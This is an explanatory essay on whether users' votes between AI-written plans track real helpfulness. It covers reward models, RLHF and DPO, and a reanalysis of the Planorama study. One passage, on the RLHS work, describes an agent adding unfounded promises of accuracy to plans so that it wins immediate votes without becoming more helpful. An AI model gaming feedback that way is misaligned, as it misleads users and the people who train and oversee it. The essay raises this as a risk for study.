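# Whether user preference feedback identifies the most helpful plans in agentic tasks

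## How plans are judged and how the judgments train an agent

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching the web, editing files, and writing and running code. Many agents write a plan before they start. Chat assistants also write plans for users to carry out themselves. To find out which plans are good, developers often show users two plans and ask them to pick one. Developers then use large numbers of these picks to rank systems or train them. The picks record which plan users thought was better, which may not be the plan that would have helped them more.

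Suppose a user wants to know what her household spends in a month. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) also uses a household budget to explain planning with a spreadsheet agent. She gives the agent her bank and credit card statements, and it offers two plans. Plan A has four steps: load both statements, sort the entries into categories, add up each category, and draw a chart. Plan B adds two steps. It removes the payments from the bank account to the card company before adding anything up, and it checks the total against the account balances before drawing the chart. She picks Plan A because it is shorter and covers everything she asked for, and the extra steps in Plan B seem unnecessary to her.

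Last month she spent £2,000, with £1,100 paid directly from her bank account and £900 charged to her card. But the bank statement also lists her £900 payment of the card bill. Plan A counts that money twice and gets £2,900, while Plan B gets £2,000. A careful agent might notice that the £900 appears twice with either plan, but nothing in Plan A would prompt it to check.

A *plan* is a sequence of steps meant to reach a goal, written before anyone carries the steps out. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, borrow a stricter definition from research on automated planning, which requires that the steps actually lead to the goal. The looser definition also covers plans that fail, such as Plan A, so they can be compared with better ones. The *executor* is the user or agent who carries the plan out. A *stated preference* is the user's answer, by vote or rating,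 about which plan or result is better. A choice between two options is a *pairwise comparison*. *Plan helpfulness* is how much a plan improves the user's result when the executor carries it out, usually measured by success and time. Balepur and colleagues, for instance, record whether a person's first answer to a question is right and how many seconds it took.

In the budget case, the user says they prefer Plan A, but Plan B is more helpful. One case doesn't show how common this mismatch is. Estimating that requires many pairs of plans and the *agreement rate*, the share of pairs in which the user votes for the plan that measured as more helpful. Choosing at random would give an agreement rate of 50%. Votes are easier to collect than measurements of helpfulness, which require someone to do the task. Balepur and colleagues also point out that the same person can't fairly try both plans on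 one question, because they already know the answer after using the first.

### Who judges, who does the work, and when

Discussions of plan feedback often run together situations in which the judge knows quite different things.

Sometimes the user who judges the plans also carries one out. She knows things the model does not, such as how well she handles a spreadsheet, how much time she has, and what she tried last week. She can read both plans before she starts, but she can't see where she will get stuck. "Find the card payments" is one line in a plan and may take forty minutes with a statement. Her vote at this point is *foresight feedback*, a judgment made before the consequences are known, and is in effect a forecast about her own work. Once she begins, she learns quickly and can repair a bad plan as she goes, but she has already voted. Sorting the entries by hand, for example, she would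 probably stop at a £900 payment with the card company's name on it.

In other cases an agent does the work after *plan approval*, the user's permission to carry out a proposed plan. Products call this a *plan mode*. The agent reads the material, often asks clarifying questions, writes a plan and waits for the user to edit it, send it back or approve it. The feature is now standard in coding agents. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how it works in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agent explores the existing code, traces its dependencies, and drafts a proposal that names the files to change and how to change them. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) announced a read-only version for Google's terminal agent in March 2026. Microsoft introduced a plan mode for Copilot in Excel the next month (*What's New in Excel (April 2026)*,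 2026).

What can be inferred from a user's approval of a plan depends on the details of these products. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user who reaches the end of planning can approve the plan and let the agent run while a second model checks its actions, approve it and review every edit herself, or keep planning. She can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Her approval may therefore mean that she trusts the plan, or only that she intends to watch the agent closely. If she approves Plan A without seeing Plan B, she has judged Plan A good enough to start on, but her approval doesn't show which of the two she would prefer.

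Users also don't review plans for every task. Claude Code opens by default in the mode where a second model does the checking, and Copilot, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, opens in a mode that edits the workbook directly. Cursor's documentation page *Plan Mode* recommends planning for complex features and unclear requirements, and making quick or familiar changes without a plan. Approvals therefore come disproportionately from harder tasks, where a reader is least likely to spot a flaw.

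When judging a plan, the reviewer has its text and her own knowledge of what she wants. A good plan may also list its assumptions. Kumar and colleagues limited the plans in their Excel prototype to seven one-sentence steps and kept out low-level detail, which makes the plans easy to read but leaves out a lot. Much of what decides the outcome is not in the plan. Felder and colleagues give the example of a network restriction, buried in another team's wiki, that made the plan's proposal impossible, and of constraints that nobody has written down. The reviewer also has to judge what the *agent* can do, and her sense of what is tedious is a poor guide to that. The extra steps in Plan B would have taken her a minute to read and required no work from her. She also cannot see whether the agent will follow the plan. In the Excel prototype, one agent writes the plan and another, with different instructions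 and tools, carries it out.

In the remaining situation, the agent has finished the work and the user gives it a thumbs up or down, or compares two results side by side. This is *hindsight feedback*, a judgment made after seeing the consequences, real or simulated. It rests on far more evidence than a vote on two texts, but the evidence has gaps. The user has a tidy sheet with a chart and a wrong total of £2,900, and she may well approve it unless she has a rough idea of the true figure. If she notices the error, she still has to work out whether the plan was bad or the agent carried out a good one badly. She also doesn't know what Plan B would have given her. Cursor advises users whose result is wrong to undo the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again, which is sensible when the fault lay in the plan. *Outcome feedback* requires no opinion because it directly measures what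 happened, for example by checking the £2,900 against the correct total.

### From votes to a trained model

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that applications now often collect preferences from users during everyday use, and that developers vary in whether they train on these preferences or only use them to compare models. Paid labellers also supply comparisons. A labeller may read two budget plans carefully, but neither plan will affect her own household's finances.

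To turn votes into something a model can learn from, developers mostly use a formula from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each option gets a positive number, its strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths added together. If one writes each strength as exp(r), where r is a score that can take any value, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

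Suppose Plan A has a score of 2 and Plan B a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 users in 100 will pick Plan A. It predicts 50 if the scores are equal and 88 if Plan A's score is 2 higher. The formula can also be used in reverse to find the difference in scores. If 75 users in 100 pick Plan A, its score must be about 1.10 higher.

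The predicted chance that one plan is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as any other pair one point apart, so a score has no zero point and cannot show that a plan would fail. If both plans would fail, one still scores higher. Lambert makes a similar point about the data, where the chosen answer is better than the one it was compared with, but both may be wrong.

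Votes are enough to compare two plans that many people have already judged, but an agent keeps writing new plans that nobody has voted on. A *reward model* can score these new plans. It is usually a language model with a small added part, and it reads a request together with a response and outputs a single score, r. Developers train it on the recorded comparisons by penalising it with the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If Plan A scores 2 and Plan B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for Plan A and 1.31 for a vote for Plan B, so the votes that the model did not expect change it most. After training on enough votes, it can score plans for tasks that no voter has seen. An agent can use these scores without any further training by, for example, writing ten plans and keeping the one that scores highest.

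*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, goes further and changes the agent's own language model. The model writes a response to a request, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting version, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, each episode consists of one request and one response, which gets a single score. When the response is a plan, the episode ends once the plan is written. Nobody carries the plan out, so the £2,900 does not affect the score.

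*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the language model on the recorded pairs without a separate reward model. Training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, each relative to how likely the starting model was to write it. In the same formula, a response's score r is now the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the starting model, times a constant. With a constant of 0.1, a model that has become twice as likely to write Plan A and half as likely to write Plan B has a score difference of 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance of a vote for Plan A. If Plan A gets more than 53% of the votes, training continues to increase the difference.

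Preference training is one of several stages. Developers first train a model on example answers, and for problems that a program can check, such as mathematics, they reward correct answers directly. Lambert describes the preference stage as mostly about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. A budget plan fits neither method fully, because its total is right or wrong but there is no answer key for the plan as a whole.

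All of this depends on one assumption about r. Rafailov and colleagues write that, in the standard method, the preferences "are assumed to be generated by some latent reward model", meaning a hidden score that governs what people choose. The mathematics doesn't specify what the score measures. It could be helpfulness, brevity, a confident tone, or a mixture that varies from one voter to the next. Training raises the score whatever it measures, so training is a good idea only if the score measures what we want to increase.

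This works even if voters make scattered mistakes, as long as they pick the more helpful plan more often than not. The more helpful plan then gets the higher score, and further votes make the ranking more reliable. The method fails when most voters make the same mistake. If 73 users in 100 prefer the plan that double-counts the card bill, the fitted scores put that plan ahead by 1, and a thousand more votes will only make that estimate more precise. Testing the reward model on new voters wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the model would predict their votes very well.

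Lambert still sees a reason to rely on comparisons, because people and models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He illustrates preferences with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. The reader can see everything she is judging, so if she likes one poem better, there is little she could be wrong about. A plan is a means to something else, so being easy to compare helps only if the difference that matters shows in the text. Balepur and colleagues write that the standard practice assumes users accurately select what helps them, but in their own test the preferred plan was often not the more helpful one.

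## Four views on what users' preferences between plans are worth

Developers could respond to this mismatch in four ways, each of which has serious defenders. They could keep collecting votes, because users know things about their own needs that no test measures. They could rely instead on what happens when someone uses the plan. They could keep asking users, but later or with a different question. Or they could decide that an assistant should aim at something other than votes or success rates.

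### Users know things that no test measures

The household budget has one right total, which makes it a bad case for trusting votes. Many tasks that people give to agents have no single right answer. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, describe an agent that installs a routine software update. The update turns out to be malicious, and the computer starts taking part in attacks on other machines. The agent could clean up quickly by cutting the network connection and killing the malicious program. It could instead restore the whole system from a backup, or it could wipe the disk, reinstall everything, change all the passwords and check the other computers on the network. The best plan depends on things the user knows and the agent mostly doesn't: whether she has a deadline that afternoon, how much work she would lose by going back to the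 backup, and how much she worries about a second attack.

Li and colleagues conclude that recovery has no single correct answer. They take their raters' frequent disagreement about which plan was better as evidence that people have different priorities. But raters who were partly guessing would also disagree, so the disagreement alone isn't enough to show that their priorities differed.

Users also leave things out of their requests. *AdaptArena* (2026) is a set of web tasks built around such omissions. In one, a user asks how long it takes to get from Carnegie Mellon University to the University of Pittsburgh without mentioning that she prefers to drive. The correct walking time would answer her question but be of no use to her. Similarly, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DSArena* that two data analyses can both reach sound conclusions but differ widely in clarity and usefulness,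 and that users weigh accuracy, completeness and waiting time differently. They therefore let users vote on complete analyses of their own data.

Li and colleagues consider it too expensive to have people judge large numbers of an agent's full runs on a computer, each of which may contain dozens of clicks and screens. A plan in ordinary language is much quicker to read, so they trained a reward model on people's choices between recovery plans. They then had an agent write several plans and carry out the one the model scored highest. They also tried giving a language model a list of the qualities people care about, but such a list doesn't specify how much each quality should count in a particular case. A reward model can learn that from the votes. When people later compared the finished recoveries, they preferred those of the agent that used the reward model. This is the best evidence that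 votes on unexecuted plans can improve what an agent does. But people's preferences were also the test of success, so the result mainly shows that votes on plans help to predict votes on finished runs.

Other researchers build reward models for *trajectories*, the full records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, argue that a judge should look at the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, because a fluent answer can contradict what the agent's tools returned. They favour pairwise comparisons because developers can use the same pairs to train a reward model, to choose the best of several runs, or to train the agent directly with DPO. Their work supports comparison as a format but gives less support to users' forecasts, because a panel of AI models supplied the labels, with people checking a sample, and the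 agents had already completed the runs.

When people choose the option that measured worse, defenders of preference data can reply that the measure was incomplete. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons of robot motions in which most of a small group of labellers preferred the motion with the lower score. A high-scoring motion can look clumsy or indirect, and the paper gives this gap as the reason for collecting preferences. A sceptic could use the same example to show that people go by appearances. Who is right depends on whether the robot's owner cares how it moves, and she may well care. A preference for the plan that gives £2,900 is harder to defend.

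### Nobody can judge a plan well before using it

Balepur and colleagues, whose participants often preferred the less helpful plan, draw the opposite conclusion. In their account, users choose this way because many flaws aren't visible in the plan's text, not because they are careless. A step that tells the user to search for something looks fine until the search engine returns the wrong article. Users have to judge a plan by what they can see, such as whether it is short or uses a method they know.

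Balepur and colleagues argue that checking plans for errors instead of asking for votes wouldn't be enough to fix this either, because most of the failures they examined happened when someone carried out a correct step badly. For example, a budget plan might correctly tell a user to sort the entries on her statement into categories. If there are three hundred entries and she is tired, she will probably get some wrong, and a plan that had her sort only the twenty largest might serve her better. How helpful a plan is depends on who uses it and with what tools, so the only sure way to find out is to watch someone use it.

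They also answer the claim that users know their own needs. In their study, people did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with one they had picked, so whatever they knew about themselves didn't help them choose. The usual remedy for disagreement among voters is to personalise, but that wouldn't help if each person's votes are a poor guide to what helps her. However, the tasks were questions with checkable answers, where private goals hardly matter. The result is much weaker evidence against votes about the malicious update.

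Balepur and colleagues want feedback from real use, and some developers already collect something like it. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes turning users' interactions with its coding agent into training signals and producing a new version of the model every five hours. The company prefers real users to simulated ones because any simulation of a user introduces errors. But *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), from the makers of the coding agent OpenHands, describes signals from real use as noisy, delayed and sparse. Its solution is to train a model to predict both the occasional human feedback and a set of behaviours visible in the record of every session. Such methods mix outcomes with opinions, so they only partly provide what Balepur and colleagues ask for.

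Balepur and colleagues also concede that measuring real use is costly and that, in subjective tasks, it is hard to say what to measure. They suggest bringing in experts, measuring outcomes only in selected cases, building agents that imitate users better, and teaching users to resist superficial features. They warn that training only on measured helpfulness could produce a paternalistic assistant, and they would still use people's preferences to decide how to make helpful plans appealing.

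### Developers ask too early, or ask the wrong question

If people choose badly because they can't see the consequences, one could show them the consequences and ask again. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *RLHS* for chatbots that give advice on purchases, restaurants and courses. They observe that the usefulness of advice depends on what the user does next and how that turns out. A person who rates the advice straight away therefore has to predict the result, and the advice itself can distort her prediction.

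Their definitions make the problem precise. Let s be the true state of the world, including the parts the user can't see, and let EU(s) be the benefit she can expect if s is the case. Then

foresight value = average of EU(s), weighted by what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average of EU(s), weighted by what a separate model of the world predicts

What the user wants is the same in both lines, and only her beliefs differ. Suppose a right budget total is worth 1 to her and a wrong one −1. After reading both plans, she thinks each has a 90% chance of giving the right total, which makes each worth 0.8. She takes 0.05 off Plan B for its extra steps, so she picks Plan A, 0.8 to 0.75. If someone then shows her that Plan A counted £900 twice, the values become −1 and 0.95, and she picks Plan B.

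Now suppose the agent adds a line to Plan A promising an accurate total, and this raises her confidence from 90% to 95%. The plan's foresight value rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but its hindsight value stays the same because the total will be just as wrong. An agent that learns from immediate votes can therefore improve its score by making people more optimistic, which may be easier than making better plans. Liang and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people or systems optimise for it.

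Waiting for real consequences takes time, and it would be wrong to let people make bad purchases just to collect their ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate what happens next, and they show the judge the result before asking for feedback. Cursor's objection to simulated users applies here, but Liang and colleagues have a partial answer. The simulator may be wrong, but its mistakes don't depend on what the agent told the user, so the agent gains nothing by misleading her. The agent can still learn to recommend a product if the simulator consistently overrates it.

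The wording of the question matters as well as the timing. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues study tasks in which people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. In one task, a car loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching a goal. If the goal is six moves away and each clip lasts three moves, a car that drives straight towards the goal ends its clip on −3 points, while a car that drives directly away and picks up two coins ends on −1. Someone who adds up the points so far prefers the detour, but someone who asks which car is making better decisions prefers the direct route, which will finish on 44 points against 40. The two people want the same thing but vote differently because they understood the question differently.

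A training algorithm has to assume that voters answer in one of these ways, and if they used the other, it will learn the wrong thing from their votes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to get people to answer in the way the algorithm assumes by showing them the relevant quantities, training them, or rewording the question, without trying to change what they want. They treat collecting preferences as survey design, in which the answers depend partly on the form. But they measure success by whether people follow the intended rule, and a user who follows it perfectly can still pick Plan A because she hasn't noticed the double count.

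### Neither votes nor success is the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the most general criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They object to the view, which they call *preferentist*, that people's preferences are the basic facts about what they value and that AI systems should satisfy those preferences.

They first argue that a preference contains little information. Formally, it is only an ordering of two options. It could mean that the person tends to choose one, that she likes it more, or that she judges it better all things considered. What she would want in a new situation depends on the reasons for her preference, which the ordering doesn't include. If she votes for Plan A because it is shorter, the developer can't tell from her vote whether she would still want the shorter plan if it skipped an important check.

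Systematic mistakes make this worse, because choices alone can't separate what a user wants from the mistakes she makes. A user who picks Plan A may care more about brevity than accuracy, or she may care about accuracy and have misjudged the plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even favouring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because it can't rule out the absurd theory that people consistently choose what they want least.

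A single score also assumes that a person can always rank her options, but sometimes she can't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between these without regarding them as equally good, yet a system that assigns each a number will rank one above the other. Preferences also change over time, and people adapt them to bad circumstances. An AI system that aims to satisfy people's current preferences may change those preferences in ways they would object to. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes this argument too and adds that standard training uses a fixed snapshot of preferences, while users and the world change.

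Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target with standards that suit the system's role. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants. It helps her make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, respects her deeper values even when her immediate request conflicts with them, and takes account of other people. In the budget case, it would tell her that the card payment might appear on both statements and ask how she wants to handle it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much existing training already works this way, since raters judge responses against standards such as following instructions and avoiding harm, rather than by what they personally want.

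Their paper argues against preferences and doesn't discuss task success at length, but the same ideal counts against using success as the only target. An agent could do perfectly by most success measures if it produced the correct £2,000 by a method the user can't follow, but she would then be unable to check the method or change it when she opens a second account.

The weak point is how to put the ideal into practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants on people's judgements of good assistance, with society deciding the standards, but those judgements are open to the same mistakes as any others. A rater who hasn't noticed the double count will probably still choose Plan A when asked which plan a good assistant would write. Asking for reasons might help a little. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people choose between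 two routes taken by a simulated robot and label their reasons, such as a shorter route or a safe distance from obstacles. A developer who knew that users picked Plan A because it was short could at least ask whether they would accept a somewhat longer plan that included a check.

### Where the views are compatible

These views are compatible in many respects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning from preferences in narrow tasks such as travel planning or buying groceries, where people readily trade cost against quality, and they regard preferences in general as useful data about what matters. They also see aiming at what people would prefer if they were better informed as a partial solution, and this is close to what Liang and colleagues try to obtain. Li and colleagues had raters score recovery plans on how well they communicated the problem and whether they respected the user's choices,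 both of which are part of the ideal of a good assistant.

A developer of a budgeting agent could use all four ideas. Votes on plans could settle how to group the spending and whether to draw a chart, and a check against the account balances could settle whether the total is right. After showing users the result of that check, the developer could ask them whether the report was useful. The developer could also require every plan to state its assumptions, whether or not users vote for plans that do. The four views differ on what to do when these methods conflict and which method should get most of the money.

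### Where they part, and what would change their minds

Li and colleagues are right only if people can foresee which plan will help, at least for the tasks the researchers care about. If users chose between plans for their own work, with their own deadlines and constraints, and still did no better than chance, it would be hard to argue that their votes contain valuable private knowledge. Balepur and colleagues would have to limit their claim to unfamiliar puzzles if users chose well.

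*Does the gap survive when an agent carries out the plan?* An agent doesn't get bored halfway through a long plan, so some of the slips that Balepur and colleagues describe might disappear. But users are poor judges of what is difficult for an agent. This is easier to test with agents than with people, because a developer can run both plans on fresh copies of the agent with no memory of the other attempt. If votes often matched results, the case against votes would be weaker where agents do the work. Agreement near chance would be a problem for products that rely on users to pick or approve the better plan.

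Liang and colleagues predict that training on votes will widen the gap between approval and measured help, because the agent learns to produce whatever fools the voters. Researchers could test this by training an agent on votes between plans and tracking both measures. If the two rose together over a long period of training, Liang and colleagues' main worry would be misplaced for plans. If approval rose while help fell, defenders of votes would need to justify training on them.

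*Does asking later, or asking better, close the gap?* If people who had seen accurate consequences still chose plans that measured worse, Liang and colleagues would need an explanation other than bad timing. If their choices closely matched the measurements, Balepur and colleagues could accept informed opinions as an easier substitute for measuring everything. It would be awkward for Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues if voters learned to answer exactly as the algorithm assumes but the resulting agents were no more useful.

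All the tests above compare votes with some measure of help, but people in this debate disagree about which measure to use. Evidence can still inform that choice. Suppose users knowingly choose a plan that is slower and no more accurate, and are still glad a month later because they understood what the agent did. Measuring only speed and accuracy would then leave out something that matters to them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would expect. If instead the plans with the highest success scores were nearly always the ones that kept users informed and in control, the philosophical distinction would remain, but developers could mostly ignore it.

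## A direct test of whether people pick the more helpful plan

Testing whether people can pick the better plan requires votes on pairs of plans and results from people who carried those plans out. The votes must not determine who carries out which plan. Balepur and colleagues built a website, Planorama, to run such a test, and 126 people used it to cast 5,584 votes and carry out plans 4,388 times. Their study remains the most direct evidence on the question.

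### What the participants did

The site had 150 school maths word problems and 150 trivia questions that linked several facts. For one trivia question, a participant has to find the performer of "Wrecking Ball", that performer's spouse, the spouse's country, and the number of stars on its flag. Balepur and colleagues started from questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly without a plan, then went through the questions twice to fix ambiguous wording and incorrect answers.

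For each question, one of four language models from 2024 wrote two plans. It was told to write plans that led quickly to the right answer without giving any of it away, and that differed from each other in strategy, detail or number of steps. Most plans had about three steps. One maths question gives the number of popcorn kernels that popped in three bags (60 out of 75, 42 out of 50 and 82 out of 100) and asks for the average percentage. One plan works out the percentage for each bag and averages the three, which gives 82. The other divides the total number of popped kernels by the total number of kernels, which gives 81.78. The site expected a whole number, which few people reading the two plans would have predicted, and a participant who typed 81.78, apparently on this question, got it wrong on the first try.

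Before starting, two thirds of the participants saw the question and both plans, in random order, and voted for the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or marked a tie. The site then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their vote, and showed it one step at a time. They had a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. They could keep trying for 180 seconds, but only the first answer counted towards accuracy. The site also recorded how long they took.

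Participants earned course credit or $1 a question, and the twelve who did best on accuracy and speed got another $50. This gave them a reason to answer well, but less reason to vote carefully, because their vote didn't affect which plan they got. Balepur and colleagues dropped seven people who failed attention checks, such as a comparison in which one plan was clearly wrong. Such checks screen out people who click at random, but probably not people who skim.

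Random assignment matters because the people who like a plan may differ from the people who don't. Suppose strong solvers get 90% of questions right and weak solvers get 50% right, whichever plan they use. If all the strong solvers chose Plan A, all the weak ones chose Plan B, and everyone followed their own choice, Plan A would look 40 points better even though the plans are equally good. When the site assigns plans by chance, strong and weak solvers end up with each plan about equally often. Many people also carry out a plan they had rejected, so the researchers can measure how well people do with those plans too.

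The randomisation was slightly imperfect because participants could skip a question or write their own plan, and Balepur and colleagues excluded attempts that used people's own plans. If people gave up more often on the worse plan, its remaining attempts would come from those who found it manageable, and the difference between the two plans would look smaller than it was.

### Turning answers and times into one measure of help

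On average, about seven people carried out each plan. With so few, one plan can still get a stronger group than the other by luck, so comparing simple averages would partly measure the people. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with *item response theory*, a method that exam designers use to separate how good a student is from how hard a question is. They treated each combination of a question and a plan as one exam item. The model has three quantities:

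- θ, a person's skill
- β, the item's difficulty
- γ, the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply success on it depends on skill

The chance that a person's first answer is right is then

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

This is the same curve that reward models use to turn a difference in scores into the chance of a vote, but here the difference is between a person's skill and an item's difficulty. Suppose a person has a skill of 1, and a question has a difficulty of 0 with Plan A and 0.5 with Plan B. If the discrimination is 1 for both, the person has a 73% chance of answering correctly with Plan A and a 62% chance with Plan B. If the discrimination is 2, the chances are 88% and 73%.

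The model treats time in a similar way, but on a logarithmic scale:

log(seconds) = base + γ(β − θ) + random variation

Difficulty and skill have swapped places because a harder item should take longer and a more skilled person should be faster. With a base of 3.5 and a discrimination of 0.5, the same person would typically take 20 seconds with Plan A and 26 with Plan B. This part of the model uses only correct answers, because a long failed attempt could mean either that the plan confused someone or that it kept her motivated to go on trying, and the time alone doesn't show which.

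Each item has one underlying difficulty, which the model rescales separately for accuracy and for time. Fitting the model gives the skills, difficulties and discriminations that best explain all the answers and times together. Both plans in a pair belong to the same question, so any difference in difficulty must come from the plans, and the plan with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful.

This works best when the two plans have similar discrimination. Suppose Plan A has a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 1, while Plan B has a difficulty of −0.5 and a discrimination of 3. The method labels Plan A as more helpful. But a person of average skill, which is 0 on this scale, has a 73% chance of success with Plan A and an 82% chance with Plan B. A person with a skill of −1 has a 50% chance with Plan A and only an 18% chance with Plan B. Which plan is more helpful therefore depends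 on the person's skill, and the label doesn't show this.

Balepur and colleagues checked that the estimated helpfulness behaves sensibly. It rises with average accuracy and falls with average time, and the model fits the data clearly worse if it ignores differences in skill. They also fitted the model to the first 80% of each person's attempts and used it to predict the rest. It predicted accuracy almost as well on the new attempts as on the old, but it was much worse at predicting times, so the timing half of the measure is less reliable.

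### How often the votes were right

Balepur and colleagues compared the majority vote on each pair with the measured label. They did the same for two alternatives that a developer might use in place of people. One was GPT-4o acting as a judge, which read both plans and predicted which would help a person more. The other was an agent built on GPT-4o, which carried out both plans with similar tools. They checked whether the plan that worked better for the agent also worked better for people.

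| Signal | Picks the plan that helped users more: maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of users' votes | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Balepur and colleagues counted a tied vote as half right, and they read all 129 pairs in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. That count and the percentages imply that most users preferred the more helpful plan in about 152 of the 300 pairs and that the vote was tied in about 19.

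With 150 pairs in each domain, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the true figure for votes could be anywhere from 44% to 60% in maths and from 48% to 64% in trivia. The pooled figure for the two domains is 54%, give or take 6 points. Votes might be no better than chance, or slightly better.

These figures look bad for voting because each one pools the votes of about 19 people. Pooling should help a lot if people make unrelated mistakes. If each voter independently had a 55% chance of picking the better plan, a majority of 19 would pick it about 67% of the time. The majorities here did far worse, which suggests that either individual voters were even closer to chance or they tended to make the same mistakes, which more votes wouldn't remove.

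Balepur and colleagues note that GPT-4o slightly beat the users, and they suggest that a third party who isn't doing the task may judge with less bias. The evidence for this is thin. The difference was less than 1 point in trivia and 6.7 points, or ten pairs, in maths. GPT-4o and the users disagreed on roughly 50 maths pairs, and GPT-4o was right on about 30 of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The agent's 62.7% in trivia is the highest figure in the table, but it drops to 58.0% when Balepur and colleagues repeat the comparison in an appendix, apparently with a fresh fit of the same model.

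### People foresaw speed better than accuracy

To check whether the result depended on item response theory, Balepur and colleagues repeated the analysis with simpler definitions of the more helpful plan. They defined it as the plan with higher average accuracy, lower average time, or higher accuracy with time as a tie-break. They conclude that votes don't accurately predict which plan is more helpful under any of these definitions. The conclusion is fair, but the figures for each definition are more interesting than it suggests.

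| Signal | Maths: accuracy alone | Maths: time alone | Trivia: accuracy alone | Trivia: time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of users' votes | 49.7% | 61.3% | 53.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 61.7% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

In maths, users' votes were no better than chance at picking the more accurate plan, but they matched the faster plan 61.3% of the time, which is outside the margin of error. GPT-4o did better than chance at spotting the more accurate plan but not much better than chance at spotting the faster one. The two results that stand out are among eight figures, and one in eight will often look striking by luck, but luck probably doesn't explain both.

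The users' half of this pattern is easy to believe, because a reader can count the steps in a plan and guess how long they will take. Judging accuracy is harder because she has to guess where she will make mistakes, and if she could do that reliably, she would make fewer. The user with the household budget likewise judged the length of Plan A correctly but missed its error.

This makes the combined figure of 52.0% a little misleading for maths. Votes seem to carry some information about speed, which could help a developer who cares mainly about that. But for most tasks people give an agent, they would rather wait another minute than get a wrong total, so information about speed is less valuable than information about correctness.

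### How much a noisy label could hide

Like the votes, the measured label is noisy. With about seven attempts per plan, the label will sometimes be wrong, and a voter who chose the more helpful plan will then count as wrong. This pulls the agreement rate towards 50%, however good the voters are.

A simplified calculation can illustrate how much, though it uses only accuracy and ignores time and skill. Suppose people succeed 80% of the time with the better plan and 60% of the time with the worse one, and seven people try each. The better plan gets more correct answers 71% of the time, the plans tie 16% of the time, and the worse plan gets more 13% of the time. If we split the ties evenly, the better plan looks better only about 79% of the time, even though the gap between them is large.

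Let *a* be the rate at which votes really pick the better plan, and let *q* be the rate at which the label does. Votes and label agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed agreement = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

With q = 0.79, an observed agreement of 55% corresponds to a true rate a of about 59%, and the pooled figure of 54% corresponds to about 57%. Voters who always picked the better plan would score only 79%, so the 54% looks slightly better than it would against a ceiling of 100%.

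The correction also widens the margin of error. The pooled range of 48% to 59% becomes roughly 47% to 66%, which is consistent both with voters guessing and with voters being right two times in three. Balepur and colleagues say the assumption that preferences reflect helpfulness "completely fails" for their plans. These numbers don't support a claim that strong, but they do show that votes fall well short of what developers would want from a training signal.

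The correction is larger when the plans' true success rates are closer. If they are 80% and 70%, the label is right only 66% of the time, and an observed 55% would mean a true rate of about 65%. The correction shrinks with more attempts. A table in the paper gives averages of 9.0 attempts per plan in maths and 7.9 in trivia. Both are higher than the 7.3 obtained by dividing 4,388 attempts by 600 plans. With nine attempts and the original gap of 20 points, the label is right 82% of the time, and an observed 55% means a true rate of 58%. The actual measure also uses time and adjusts for skill, so its labels may be somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest.

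Balepur and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 pairs were near ties, which matters a great deal. If two plans are equally good, there is no right choice, and votes will match the label half the time whatever people know. Suppose half the pairs were exact ties and the other half had the gap of 20 points. An observed 55% would then mean that voters picked the better plan 67% of the time when there was one. Near ties are quite likely in this study because the same model wrote both plans in a pair in one go, under instructions to make both correct and fast.

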